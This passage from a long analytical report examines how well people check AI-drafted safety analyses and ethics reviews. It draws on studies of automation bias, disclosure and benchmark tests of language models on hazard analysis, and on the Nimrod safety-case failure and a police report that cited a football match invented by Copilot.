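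In real clinics, edits to AI-drafted replies don't necessarily show that clinicians checked them for errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such replies, most of them simulations. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. But researchers commonly measured how much the text changed, and a doctor can shorten a reply and make its greeting warmer without noticing that it omits a warning.

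A randomised trial comes closer to isolating the effect of a bad draft. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult other sources. Training therefore did not remove the problem, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it, because there was no untrained group.

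Experience partly protects people from being misled by AI. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms alongside assessments that supposedly came from an AI system. Less experienced radiologists got about 80% of cases right when the assessment was correct and about 22% when it was wrong, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports. Very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80% to 45%, so wrong assessments misled even them in many cases they could probably have judged correctly alone.

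### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

A company could ask reviewers to record their own findings before they see the draft. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to commit to provisional findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they became more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which looks like the defensiveness that Tetlock and his co-authors saw in people who had taken a position. The extra step did not make them slower.

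In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) compared having the AI or the clinician give an opinion first in written diagnoses. Seventy clinicians worked through cases with a specially adapted language model. They scored about 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. The model was usually right, so clinicians had little to gain from resisting it.

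Neither study settles the matter for hazard analysis, because participants in both were asked about a case in front of them, not about failures that nobody had raised. A list of hazards that the resin engineer wrote beforehand would be useful even if it did not improve her judgement, because she could compare it with the draft. If she had written "power cut" on it, she would have seen that the draft did not include one. The comparison would have to be part of the procedure, since an engineer who feels committed to her own list might otherwise dismiss hazards that only the AI found.

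### Where the signature goes

For several years, a popular piece of advice was to have people sign a form at the top, before filling it in. Signing first was supposed to remind them of their moral standards while they could still act on them. The advice came from a 2012 paper by Shu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In one experiment, 37% of participants who signed first overstated their earnings on a puzzle task, compared with 79% of those who signed at the end. In a field study with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the end. Higher mileage meant a higher premium, so the customers who signed first were presumably more honest.

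In 2020 the original team and two new colleagues found no benefit from signing first, either in five related experiments or in a direct repeat of the laboratory study with 1,235 participants. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Among other oddities, the customers' recorded mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

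This removes the evidence for moving a declaration to the top of a form. The failed claim was about when people sign, so its failure does not show that signatures are useless. The studies also measured whether people lied about things they already knew, such as their mileage. The resin engineer did not know about the pumps' power supply, and she could not have learned about it from a reminder to be honest. Whether or not signing changes how people think, a signature can still identify who approved a document and expose them to questions.

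The wording above a signature may matter more than where the signature goes. In a much larger experiment, Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a game in which they could evade tax for real money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the rest had no clear effect. An engineer who hasn't traced the safety pumps can sign "I take full responsibility for this analysis" in good faith, but would have to lie to sign "I have traced each safety pump to its power supply". It would be worth testing whether the more specific statement makes engineers check more.

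### What disclosure does to readers

Many attribution rules also require people to say that they used AI, which can make others trust them less. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this effect consistently in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). In one, investors read about a firm that had used AI to help make an advertisement. In another, clients judged a graphic designer. Trust fell by 18% among the investors and 20% among the clients, according to *AI transparency with customers*, a summary by the software vendor Datbot.

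Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that neither rewording the disclosure of AI use nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. This should encourage disclosure only among people who expect to be caught, and the low disclosure rates in academic journals suggest that few authors do.

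In safety work, it could be useful for readers to trust an AI-drafted risk assessment a little less, if they then check it more closely. But Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person, and a reader can trust an engineer less without checking any of the engineer's drawings.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) did measure checking, in an experiment on news articles. It gave 40 readers articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure. Readers checked the article's sources more often with either disclosure, and most often with the detailed one, which about two-thirds said they preferred. For journalists, this is a trade-off between trust and openness. For a safety document, the detailed disclosure looks better on both counts, since the rule is meant to make managers check the sources. However, forty news readers are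 weak evidence for a policy, and their interest in the topic also affected whether they checked.

### What disclosure does to the person disclosing

Disclosure may also change how carefully people behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure. The advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more if the estimators' guesses were accurate, about $20 when they earned more if the guesses were high, and about $24 when they earned more for high guesses and the estimators were told this.

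The estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than they would have without the disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to counteract the discount they expect, or because they feel free to do so once the other person has been warned.

Only the second reason applies easily to AI drafting. An engineer who writes "AI helped to prepare this analysis" has no motive to exaggerate, but she might feel that checking is now partly the reader's job, and both of them could then check less carefully. A disclosure that also listed what she had checked would make this less likely. This is a guess based on an experiment about coins and money.

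Later studies found circumstances in which disclosure works better. Church and Kuang (2009) let investors pay to punish advisers, and disclosure then reduced biased advice instead of increasing it. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Many who knew they would have to disclose a conflict avoided it so that they could truthfully say they had none. The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid the conflict, and nobody could penalise them for bad advice. Disclosure therefore seems to work better when a forum can impose consequences.

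The equivalent of avoiding a conflict would be avoiding AI, which may or may not make an analysis safer. A safety regulator would probably prefer engineers to avoid unchecked AI text. Requiring them to list unchecked parts, as the Linux project does for bugs found with AI, could encourage this, because they would have to check everything to have nothing to declare.

### From the laboratory to the plant

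The participants were mostly students, online volunteers, doctors and pilots, and none of the studies set out to recruit safety engineers or ethics committee members. Doctors editing messages are a reasonable stand-in for a manager approving a short risk assessment, but a safety case takes months and involves colleagues who can challenge each other. Missing a planted error in an experiment also harms nobody. People might be more careful when the danger is real, or less careful under real deadlines.

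Planted errors are also more common than real ones. Half of the cases given to one group in the Pakistani trial contained an error, whereas a good model in 2026 might draft dozens of sound pages for each serious mistake. Rarer errors could be harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewing documents works similarly, experiments with planted errors underestimate how often a signatory will miss a serious mistake.

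Laboratory experiments have held people accountable only briefly. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability that suited his question about people working with automation, and both had an authority figure present. He tested 40 people playing a computer game without an authority figure. Those who expected an interview afterwards played differently from those who thought nobody was collecting data, but they did not report feeling significantly better prepared to justify their decisions.

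Wilkins also points out that most experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. His players expected to be interviewed as soon as the game ended. An engineer who has signed 49 AI-drafted analyses without being asked about any of them has good reason to expect no questions about the fiftieth.

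## Tests of AI-drafted safety analyses and ethics reviews

In most of the experiments on checking, researchers chose which errors to plant. A real signatory faces whatever errors the model made, and some of these are much easier to find than others. Several teams have tried to find out what models get wrong by having them carry out a hazard analysis or an ethics review and having experts either do the same task or mark the model's work.

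### Three kinds of error

The AI-drafted analysis of the resin plant could be wrong in three ways, each of which needs a different kind of check.

| Error | Example at the resin plant | How a checker can find it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact or citation | The draft gives the wrong pressure setting for a relief valve | Look it up |
| Faulty inference | "There are two cooling pumps, so a total loss of cooling is very unlikely" | Reason through it, asking what could stop both pumps |
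| Missing hazard | The draft never considers that a tanker driver could unload the wrong chemical | Do a separate analysis and compare the two |

The pumps' shared electricity supply is a borderline case. The draft doesn't mention it, but an engineer who questioned the inference about two pumps might still discover it, whereas nothing in the draft would lead her to the tanker driver.

### False facts

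Newer language models seem to invent fewer references in safety work than early chatbots, which were notorious for it. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that uses language models for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts list the commands that people and machines give within a system, then work out how each could cause harm if it were given, not given, mistimed or kept up for the wrong length of time. The tool's instructions forbid the model to make up standards. Of the 156 safety constraints it wrote using recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8, 118 cited a reference that a reader could verify and the other 38 cited nothing. A missing reference is much more useful to a reviewer than a fake standard because it shows where to look.

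Background knowledge was also fairly good in a test on reactor safety. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 describe a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator and analyse how the operators might err, without giving it any plant documents. Two experts in the analysis method reviewed the result. The accident sequence was technically coherent, with realistic procedures and alarms, but two of the pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. Each setting could be right for some plant but wrong for the one being analysed, so a reviewer would need that plant's documents to notice the error.

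*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared two older models on an easier task, summarising Japanese clinical trial documents for an ethics committee. GPT-4, from 2023, described the study's aims and background with full accuracy in three of ten attempts, and GPT-4o, from 2024, did so in eight. Both described the study design and the risks to participants correctly every time. One error was shortening "trastuzumab BS", a near-copy of a cancer drug, to the name of the original. Only one person marked the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

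### Faulty inferences

Chemical plants often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the pipes and vessels asking what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature deviated from the design. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same plant drawing to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19–37% of their accident scenarios made sense. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest rate, 37%, only about 13 of those would make sense.

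A manager who judged these worksheets by whether they looked like a HAZOP would probably have approved them. The models also suggested mostly procedural safeguards, such as telling operators to check something. This is a weakness because an instruction is usually easier to ignore than a physical safeguard such as a valve.

These models were already old when the study appeared. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from the car industry. Their 3,000 cases all concern a car that drives forward when it shouldn't, and they tested the models on 1,000 of them. For each case, the model described the accident and identified who was at risk. It then rated how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and whether the driver could avoid the accident. A fixed table in the industry standard converts those ratings into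 a safety grade, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are.

With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for covering the people at risk. The models did much worse at assigning safety grades. The best model got 53% of them right, and the top score was 0.26 out of 1 on a stricter measure that counts rare grades as heavily as common ones. In 14.9% of the cases that experts thought needed a safety grade, the models assigned none. This figure rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, which is worrying because a written explanation makes an answer look more trustworthy.

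Some errors were overcautious. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought the driver could easily avoid a collision, but the model rated the situation as almost uncontrollable, which raised the grade by two steps. Mistakes like this cost money but do little direct harm.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that assigned ratings by a few fixed rules, such as treating any accident involving a pedestrian as severe. It beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on the final grade. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries before a third settled the rest, so disagreement among experts can't explain results this poor. But those engineers had trained together on the definitions, while the models had only brief instructions and the three examples.

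### Missing hazards

In the car study, the models often left out important details, such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility, and scored only about 0.2 out of 1 for describing how the accident would unfold. That score may be a little unfair. In one published example, the experts' description mentions a downhill road but the printed scenario doesn't, so the model may not have been given that detail. An AI could easily miss details at the resin plant for the same reason if nobody gives it the electrical drawings.

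Wu and colleagues told the models what had gone wrong with the car, so they did not test whether models notice hazards. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing this. It uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences. A language model wrote reports on engine faults, and the researchers measured how many of the causal chains in the FMEA each report covered. The model covered 34% of them from its own knowledge and 71% when it was given the FMEA. With the FMEA, its hallucination rate was 12%, mostly from citing sensors that were not part of the results. Coverage and hallucination rates measure different things, but the reports seem to have left out more than they invented, even when the model had the FMEA.

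A written procedure can make some omissions easy to spot. In the nuclear test, Claude Opus 4.1 skipped the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis, and named the "dominant" failure modes without calculating any probabilities. The experts noticed because the method's manual lists the required steps. An ethics office can similarly check a consent form against written guidance. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* used 32 standard questions to check the information sheets from six trials against British guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, found more departures from the guidance than ChatGPT-4o or Microsoft's Copilot.

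Tetteh and colleagues build this kind of check into their tool. For each listed command, the tool creates a blank for each of the four ways the command could be unsafe. The model must fill in each blank or explain why that way does not apply, so it cannot skip one without explanation. But the model also writes the list of the system's commands, with no blanks to guide it, and the tool creates no blanks for a command missing from that list.

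Repeated queries are another possible remedy, but they can lower precision, the share of listed items that are correct. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tried them on an STPA task and found that precision fell steadily as the number of queries increased, leaving the reviewer more wrong items to reject. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which used a language model to generate accident scenarios for an STPA, sensibly tells readers to treat its results as candidates, not as a complete list.

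### Arguments in safety cases

There is less evidence on safety cases. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works for NASA, eight of which had tested how well the models performed. Some of those tests were quizzes on the notation for safety arguments, with answers available in online manuals. Others compared a model's output with a human-written argument. In one, a model looked for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail, in 58 claims about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had listed.

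Graydon and Lehman object that the human examples were published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small. A real safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Graydon and Lehman conclude that there was no evidence the ability extends to full safety arguments in any field. Models have improved a lot since then, but a higher score on the same published examples could still come from repeating them. A better test would use a complete safety case that has never been public.

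### What people miss

Experts working without AI miss things too. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj) reports a test in which two experienced ethicists reviewed a proposal to collect videos about children who promote beauty products. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both free to use in early 2025, each reviewed it five times. One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but only three issues appeared on both lists.

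All ten AI reports raised those three issues. Seven also raised data security, which neither ethicist had mentioned, although the data concerned children. The AI reports also covered conflicts of interest and how the researchers would share their findings, which the ethicists had missed. None of the reports mentioned the environmental impact of using AI or whether the study legally counted as research on human subjects, both of which the ethicists had raised. The second issue affects what a committee can require.

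The comparison slightly favours the AI, because ten reports are likely to cover more issues than two. Each AI report listed between six and nine issues, fewer than the more thorough ethicist did. Running the same model again is also a limited safeguard. All five GPT-4o reports mentioned possible bias in the selection of subjects, but none of Claude's did, so a researcher who used only Claude would probably not have been alerted to it however many times she ran the model.

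Older models could often find an ethical problem once someone pointed to it. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes earlier tests by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan in which models overlooked crucial issues but usually corrected this after a specific follow-up question, such as one about how to design the consent form. In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) report that using several prompts improved the answers on placebos and risks to participants. This helps committee members who know what to ask, but they are also the least likely to have missed the issue themselves.

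Inconsistency is a common problem among committees and engineers. Fukataki and colleagues note that some Japanese review boards write detailed comments under set headings, while others may write little more than "no issues". In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) expects five experienced engineers analysing the same system to produce five different fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident. So it would be unfair to reject an AI draft for being incomplete if the alternative is one tired engineer's incomplete list.

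Models look most useful for systematic work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at going through the STPA checklist for each command, a task people find tedious. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on STPA tasks taken from real analyses by engineers and researchers.

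Models have done less well when working alone. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini struggled with systems thinking and did not follow up on their earlier answers. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, concluded that an early ChatGPT might be inadequate by itself but could outperform human experts with careful design.

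In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, the safety researcher Robin Bloomfield (2025) suggests that engineers should justify using AI for now, but may eventually have to justify not using it. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models are useful because they have absorbed common patterns of argument and failure, a printed checklist of those patterns might help people just as much.

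### Which errors remain as models improve

False facts seem to be declining fastest, and software can help find those that remain. Faulty inferences were still common in 2026, at least when models had to rate a risk. The trend in missing hazards is harder to determine, because measuring them requires a complete list of hazards, which nobody has. Siddique points out that some failures are discovered only through accidents, often years after the design is final.

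Better models probably leave out less. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 desirable safeguards, such as keeping a log, appeared in the analysis. A strong pair of models found 26 and a weaker pair found 15. The tool's instructions already covered these safeguards, so both scores are inflated, but the gap between them is large.

Missing hazards are likely to make up most of the errors in signed documents, even if all three kinds of error decline together, because reviewers catch false facts and faulty inferences more easily. As an invented example, suppose a draft has ten errors of each kind, and the reviewer catches nine false facts, five faulty inferences and one missing hazard. Nine of the 15 remaining errors are missing hazards. If a better model made half as many errors of every kind and the reviewer caught the same share of each, the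 proportions would stay the same.

Siddique suggests that reviewers find so few missing hazards because checking what is on the page has a clear end and shows visible progress, whereas a search for what is absent could go on indefinitely. He ran no experiment, but guesses from research into automation bias that engineers reviewing an AI draft spend 60–70% of their effort on verification. He also thinks an engineer who finds a hazard the AI did not list may doubt herself and drop it.

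### What a spot check can find

A busy signatory may check a sample of the draft. Suppose, for illustration, that the 80-page resin analysis contains 400 factual claims, eight of them wrong. In two hours, the engineer could spend 18 seconds on each claim, or choose 50 at random and spend nearly two and a half minutes on each.

She meets no error if all eight wrong claims happen to be among the 350 she leaves unchecked. The chance that the first is among them is 350 in 400. If it is, 349 unchecked places remain out of 399 for the second, and so on down to the eighth:

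350/400 × 349/399 × 348/398 × … × 343/393 ≈ 0.34

So about one time in three, she would see 50 correct claims and might reasonably conclude that the document was sound. This also assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. Larger samples do better:

| Claims checked | Chance of meeting no wrong claim | Wrong claims found, on average | Chance of meeting a hazard the draft omits |
|---|---|---|---|
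| 25 | 59% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 34% | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.4% | 4 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The last column never changes because she samples only from claims in the draft, which don't include omitted hazards. She could check all 400, correct all eight errors and still have an analysis that leaves out the tanker driver. At best, a claim she is checking might remind her of something missing, as with the two pumps. Random sampling also treats a misprinted valve number and a wrong statement about the cooling system as equally important, so she would do better to check every claim that the plant's safety depends on before sampling the rest.

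She needs a second list to find missing hazards. Siddique recommends that people either work independently of the AI and combine the results, or finish their own analysis first and then ask the AI for gaps. Comparing two independent lists can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The two ethicists found five and ten issues, with three in common, which suggests a total of 5 × 10 ÷ 3, or about 17. Together they had found 12 different issues, and the ten AI reports brought the number to 15.

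With numbers this small, the closeness may be luck. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent and that every issue is equally easy to find, so it tends to underestimate the number of issues when both reviewers are prone to missing the same ones. If the engineer and the AI both worked from drawings that leave out the electricity supply, their lists might be nearly identical, and the estimated number of missed issues would be close to zero.

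## Real cases of delegated and AI-assisted safety analysis

Researchers can count the errors in an analysis that AI drafts for a test, but nobody relies on that analysis afterwards. In two British cases, people relied on a faulty document, and investigators later traced who had written, checked and approved it. The first document was a safety case for a military aircraft, written before language models existed. It should have prevented an accident that killed 14 people. The second was a police report on the risks of a football match, which mentioned an earlier match that an AI tool had invented.

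### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan. Fire then broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, but the Royal Air Force (RAF) had photographs and some recording equipment. Its board of inquiry concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling, or leaked from a pipe or coupling, and caught fire on a hot-air duct.

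The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to work out where responsibility lay. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The safety case was the best opportunity to catch these flaws. Work on it lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

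Three organisations were involved: the manufacturer BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology firm that acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives roughly this sequence:

1. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The risk of fire from the hot duct, listed as Hazard H73, was in both groups.
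2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open, many of them with only a vague recommendation that someone should do further work.
3. QinetiQ sent a representative to the critical meeting who did not know enough about the project. It later signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports.
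4. The ministry's team signed off the work too, without reading the reports carefully.
5. In the third phase, the team assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 as "tolerable".

Somebody had already thought of the duct and put it on the hazard list as H73. Identifying a hazard that the list omits is usually the hardest part for a later reviewer. A manager who checked the reports for unresolved hazards would have found a possible fire among them.

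Each organisation relied on the others, and because all three approved the same document, each could easily believe that another had read it. The ministry assumed that BAE Systems had done the analysis and that QinetiQ had checked it. QinetiQ had never clarified its role. BAE Systems left work for someone else to finish and let the others think that little remained. All three also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case seemed like paperwork.

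The people who knew the aircraft best had no part in the safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write it, and that very few people there knew it existed. The sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

In the same speech he described the safety case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer. His review is more precise, and the difference matters because the ministry's own staff gave H73 its fatal rating. Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough if the same staff had done it in the same way.

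Haddon-Cave found that these problems extended beyond one aircraft. Outside consultants routinely wrote military safety cases about equipment they might never have seen. The documents gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the analysis was right. Years earlier, a senior railway inspector had told the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective" unless the company's own people took part.

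### Who answered for the Nimrod

Haddon-Cave criticised both organisations and individuals, much as Thompson recommends for the problem of many hands. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* lists the people he named.

| Where they worked | Whom the review named | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, senior command | Two successive chiefs of defence logistics | They pursued a 20% cut in costs without enough thought for its effect on safety |
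| Ministry of Defence, Nimrod team | The team leader, the head of air vehicle and the safety manager | The leader signed off without reasonable care, the head of air vehicle delegated the whole project, and the safety manager rated hazards carelessly |
| BAE Systems | The chief airworthiness engineer, the task leader and the avionics manager | They managed the work badly and let the customer think it was complete |
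| QinetiQ | The task manager and the technical assurance manager | The first signed off, or approved the signing off of, reports he had not read, and the second failed to prevent it |

The safety manager, a civilian called Frank Walsh, was in a position rather like that of Dana Holt, the temporary manager with one evening to approve a solvent assessment. Haddon-Cave thought that Walsh was too inexperienced to manage the project and that his superiors should never have left him to do it with so little supervision. He still criticised Walsh, most seriously for covering up his mistakes when he realised he had overlooked things. This is close to how a "just culture" is supposed to work, because Walsh's superiors were held responsible for giving him a job he could not do, and he was held responsible only for how he handled it, above all for hiding his mistakes.

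Haddon-Cave's review was good at obtaining explanations, but he could not punish anybody. Witnesses described what they had done and why, and he could compare their accounts with the documents. For instance, he rejected one BAE Systems manager's claim to have kept only a "top level" eye on the project.

In December 2009, RAF police began investigating George Baber, who led the ministry's team, and Michael Eagles, his head of air vehicle. The RAF had by then promoted Baber. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that Baber would be tried, but he was not. According to Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims*, Baber never faced disciplinary action, and investigators told the relatives that his seniority and refusal to answer questions had frustrated their investigation.

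People suspected of a crime are generally entitled to stay silent, so the investigators with the most power to punish may get the least explanation. This complicates the fourth condition of answerability, which requires a forum that can both ask questions and impose consequences. Different bodies may be better at each of these tasks.

The ministry had already accepted liability. In March 2009, after two of the families sued, it admitted in court papers that the aircraft had not been airworthy and that it had breached its duty of care. The families learned who had signed what only months later, from the review.

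BAE Systems responded to the review that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ said it would learn from the findings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE Systems had a point about the fuel, since Haddon-Cave could identify only its most likely source, but that uncertainty does not excuse leaving the fire risk unassessed. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct had ignited the fuel, and accident investigators in Britain and the United States confirmed the board of inquiry's main conclusions.

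Haddon-Cave's claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident is plausible but harder to establish. Someone would have had to rate H73 correctly, and the ministry would then have had to pay for a modification or restrict the aircraft's use while cutting costs and fighting in Afghanistan. Still, a written warning of a catastrophic fire would have been much harder to ignore than a hazard rated as tolerable.

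The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement in *Nimrod Review* (2009). It agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority, name duty holders and change how it produced safety cases. Haddon-Cave had recommended that the armed forces write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he argued more generally that an organisation that has to outsource work should not outsource its thinking, and must know enough to question what it buys.

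Specifying what a signature means also helps. Ministry of Defence guidance on safety case reports distinguishes three kinds of approval. A signatory who agrees to a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. One who endorses it confirms that it meets policy and good practice, and one who authorises it accepts responsibility for issuing it. QinetiQ could not honestly have agreed to or endorsed reports that none of its staff had read.

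### The police report with an invented match

The second case began when Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group had to consider whether visiting fans should attend Aston Villa's football match against the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The group, which advises on whether public events can go ahead safely, relied on West Midlands Police to assess the risk. Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier had led to serious disorder, and a terrorist had attacked a synagogue in Manchester on 2 October.

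Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, gives his preliminary findings, which include this sequence of events:

- **1 October:** a West Midlands officer discussed the Amsterdam match with Dutch police by video. Nobody recorded the call. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away.
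- **7 October:** the force's silver commander, who was responsible for planning the operation, briefed the safety group in person. Cooke found this briefing broadly accurate.
- **10 October:** the gold commander, who set the overall strategy, sent the group's chair a letter containing several inaccurate statements.
- **16 October:** officers briefed the group again, without repeating those statements. The group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.
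- **24 October:** after public criticism of that advice, the group met again. The chair had asked for a written report on the force's information and intelligence, and the silver commander had prepared one.

The written report of 24 October, which contained the invented match, came eight days after the group's original advice, so it cannot have caused that advice. But the report mattered because the chair said the group would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Cooke also thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they first recommended the ban.

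He listed eight inaccuracies in the report, all but the first about the match in Amsterdam.

| What the police report stated | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The force's own records gave about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and wrongly presented the result as fact |
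| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One Dutch report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into a river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
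| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke traced only the first of these errors to AI. A member of the force told inspectors that the match came from a search using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". That error was the easiest to catch, since anyone could have looked up West Ham's fixtures.

The error about the river was much worse, because it turned a Maccabi fan who had been a victim into a group of attackers. The figure of 5,000 officers may have been a misunderstanding. The Dutch commanders said they had given the force that figure as the number of officers they understood France had deployed for a match in Paris. Without a recording or the original notes, inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said on the call or how the West Midlands officer had understood it.

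Nearly all the errors made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, had affected the force's assessment. He found no evidence that antisemitism had contributed to its recommendation. A rule requiring the force to disclose its use of AI might have led someone to check the West Ham match, but it would have done little about the other seven errors.

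The force's intelligence staff were supposed to validate information of this kind, and doing so might have caught more of them. But some of the material in the report never went through the intelligence staff, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. As with QinetiQ's review, a check was required but nobody did it properly.

### What the chief constable said about AI

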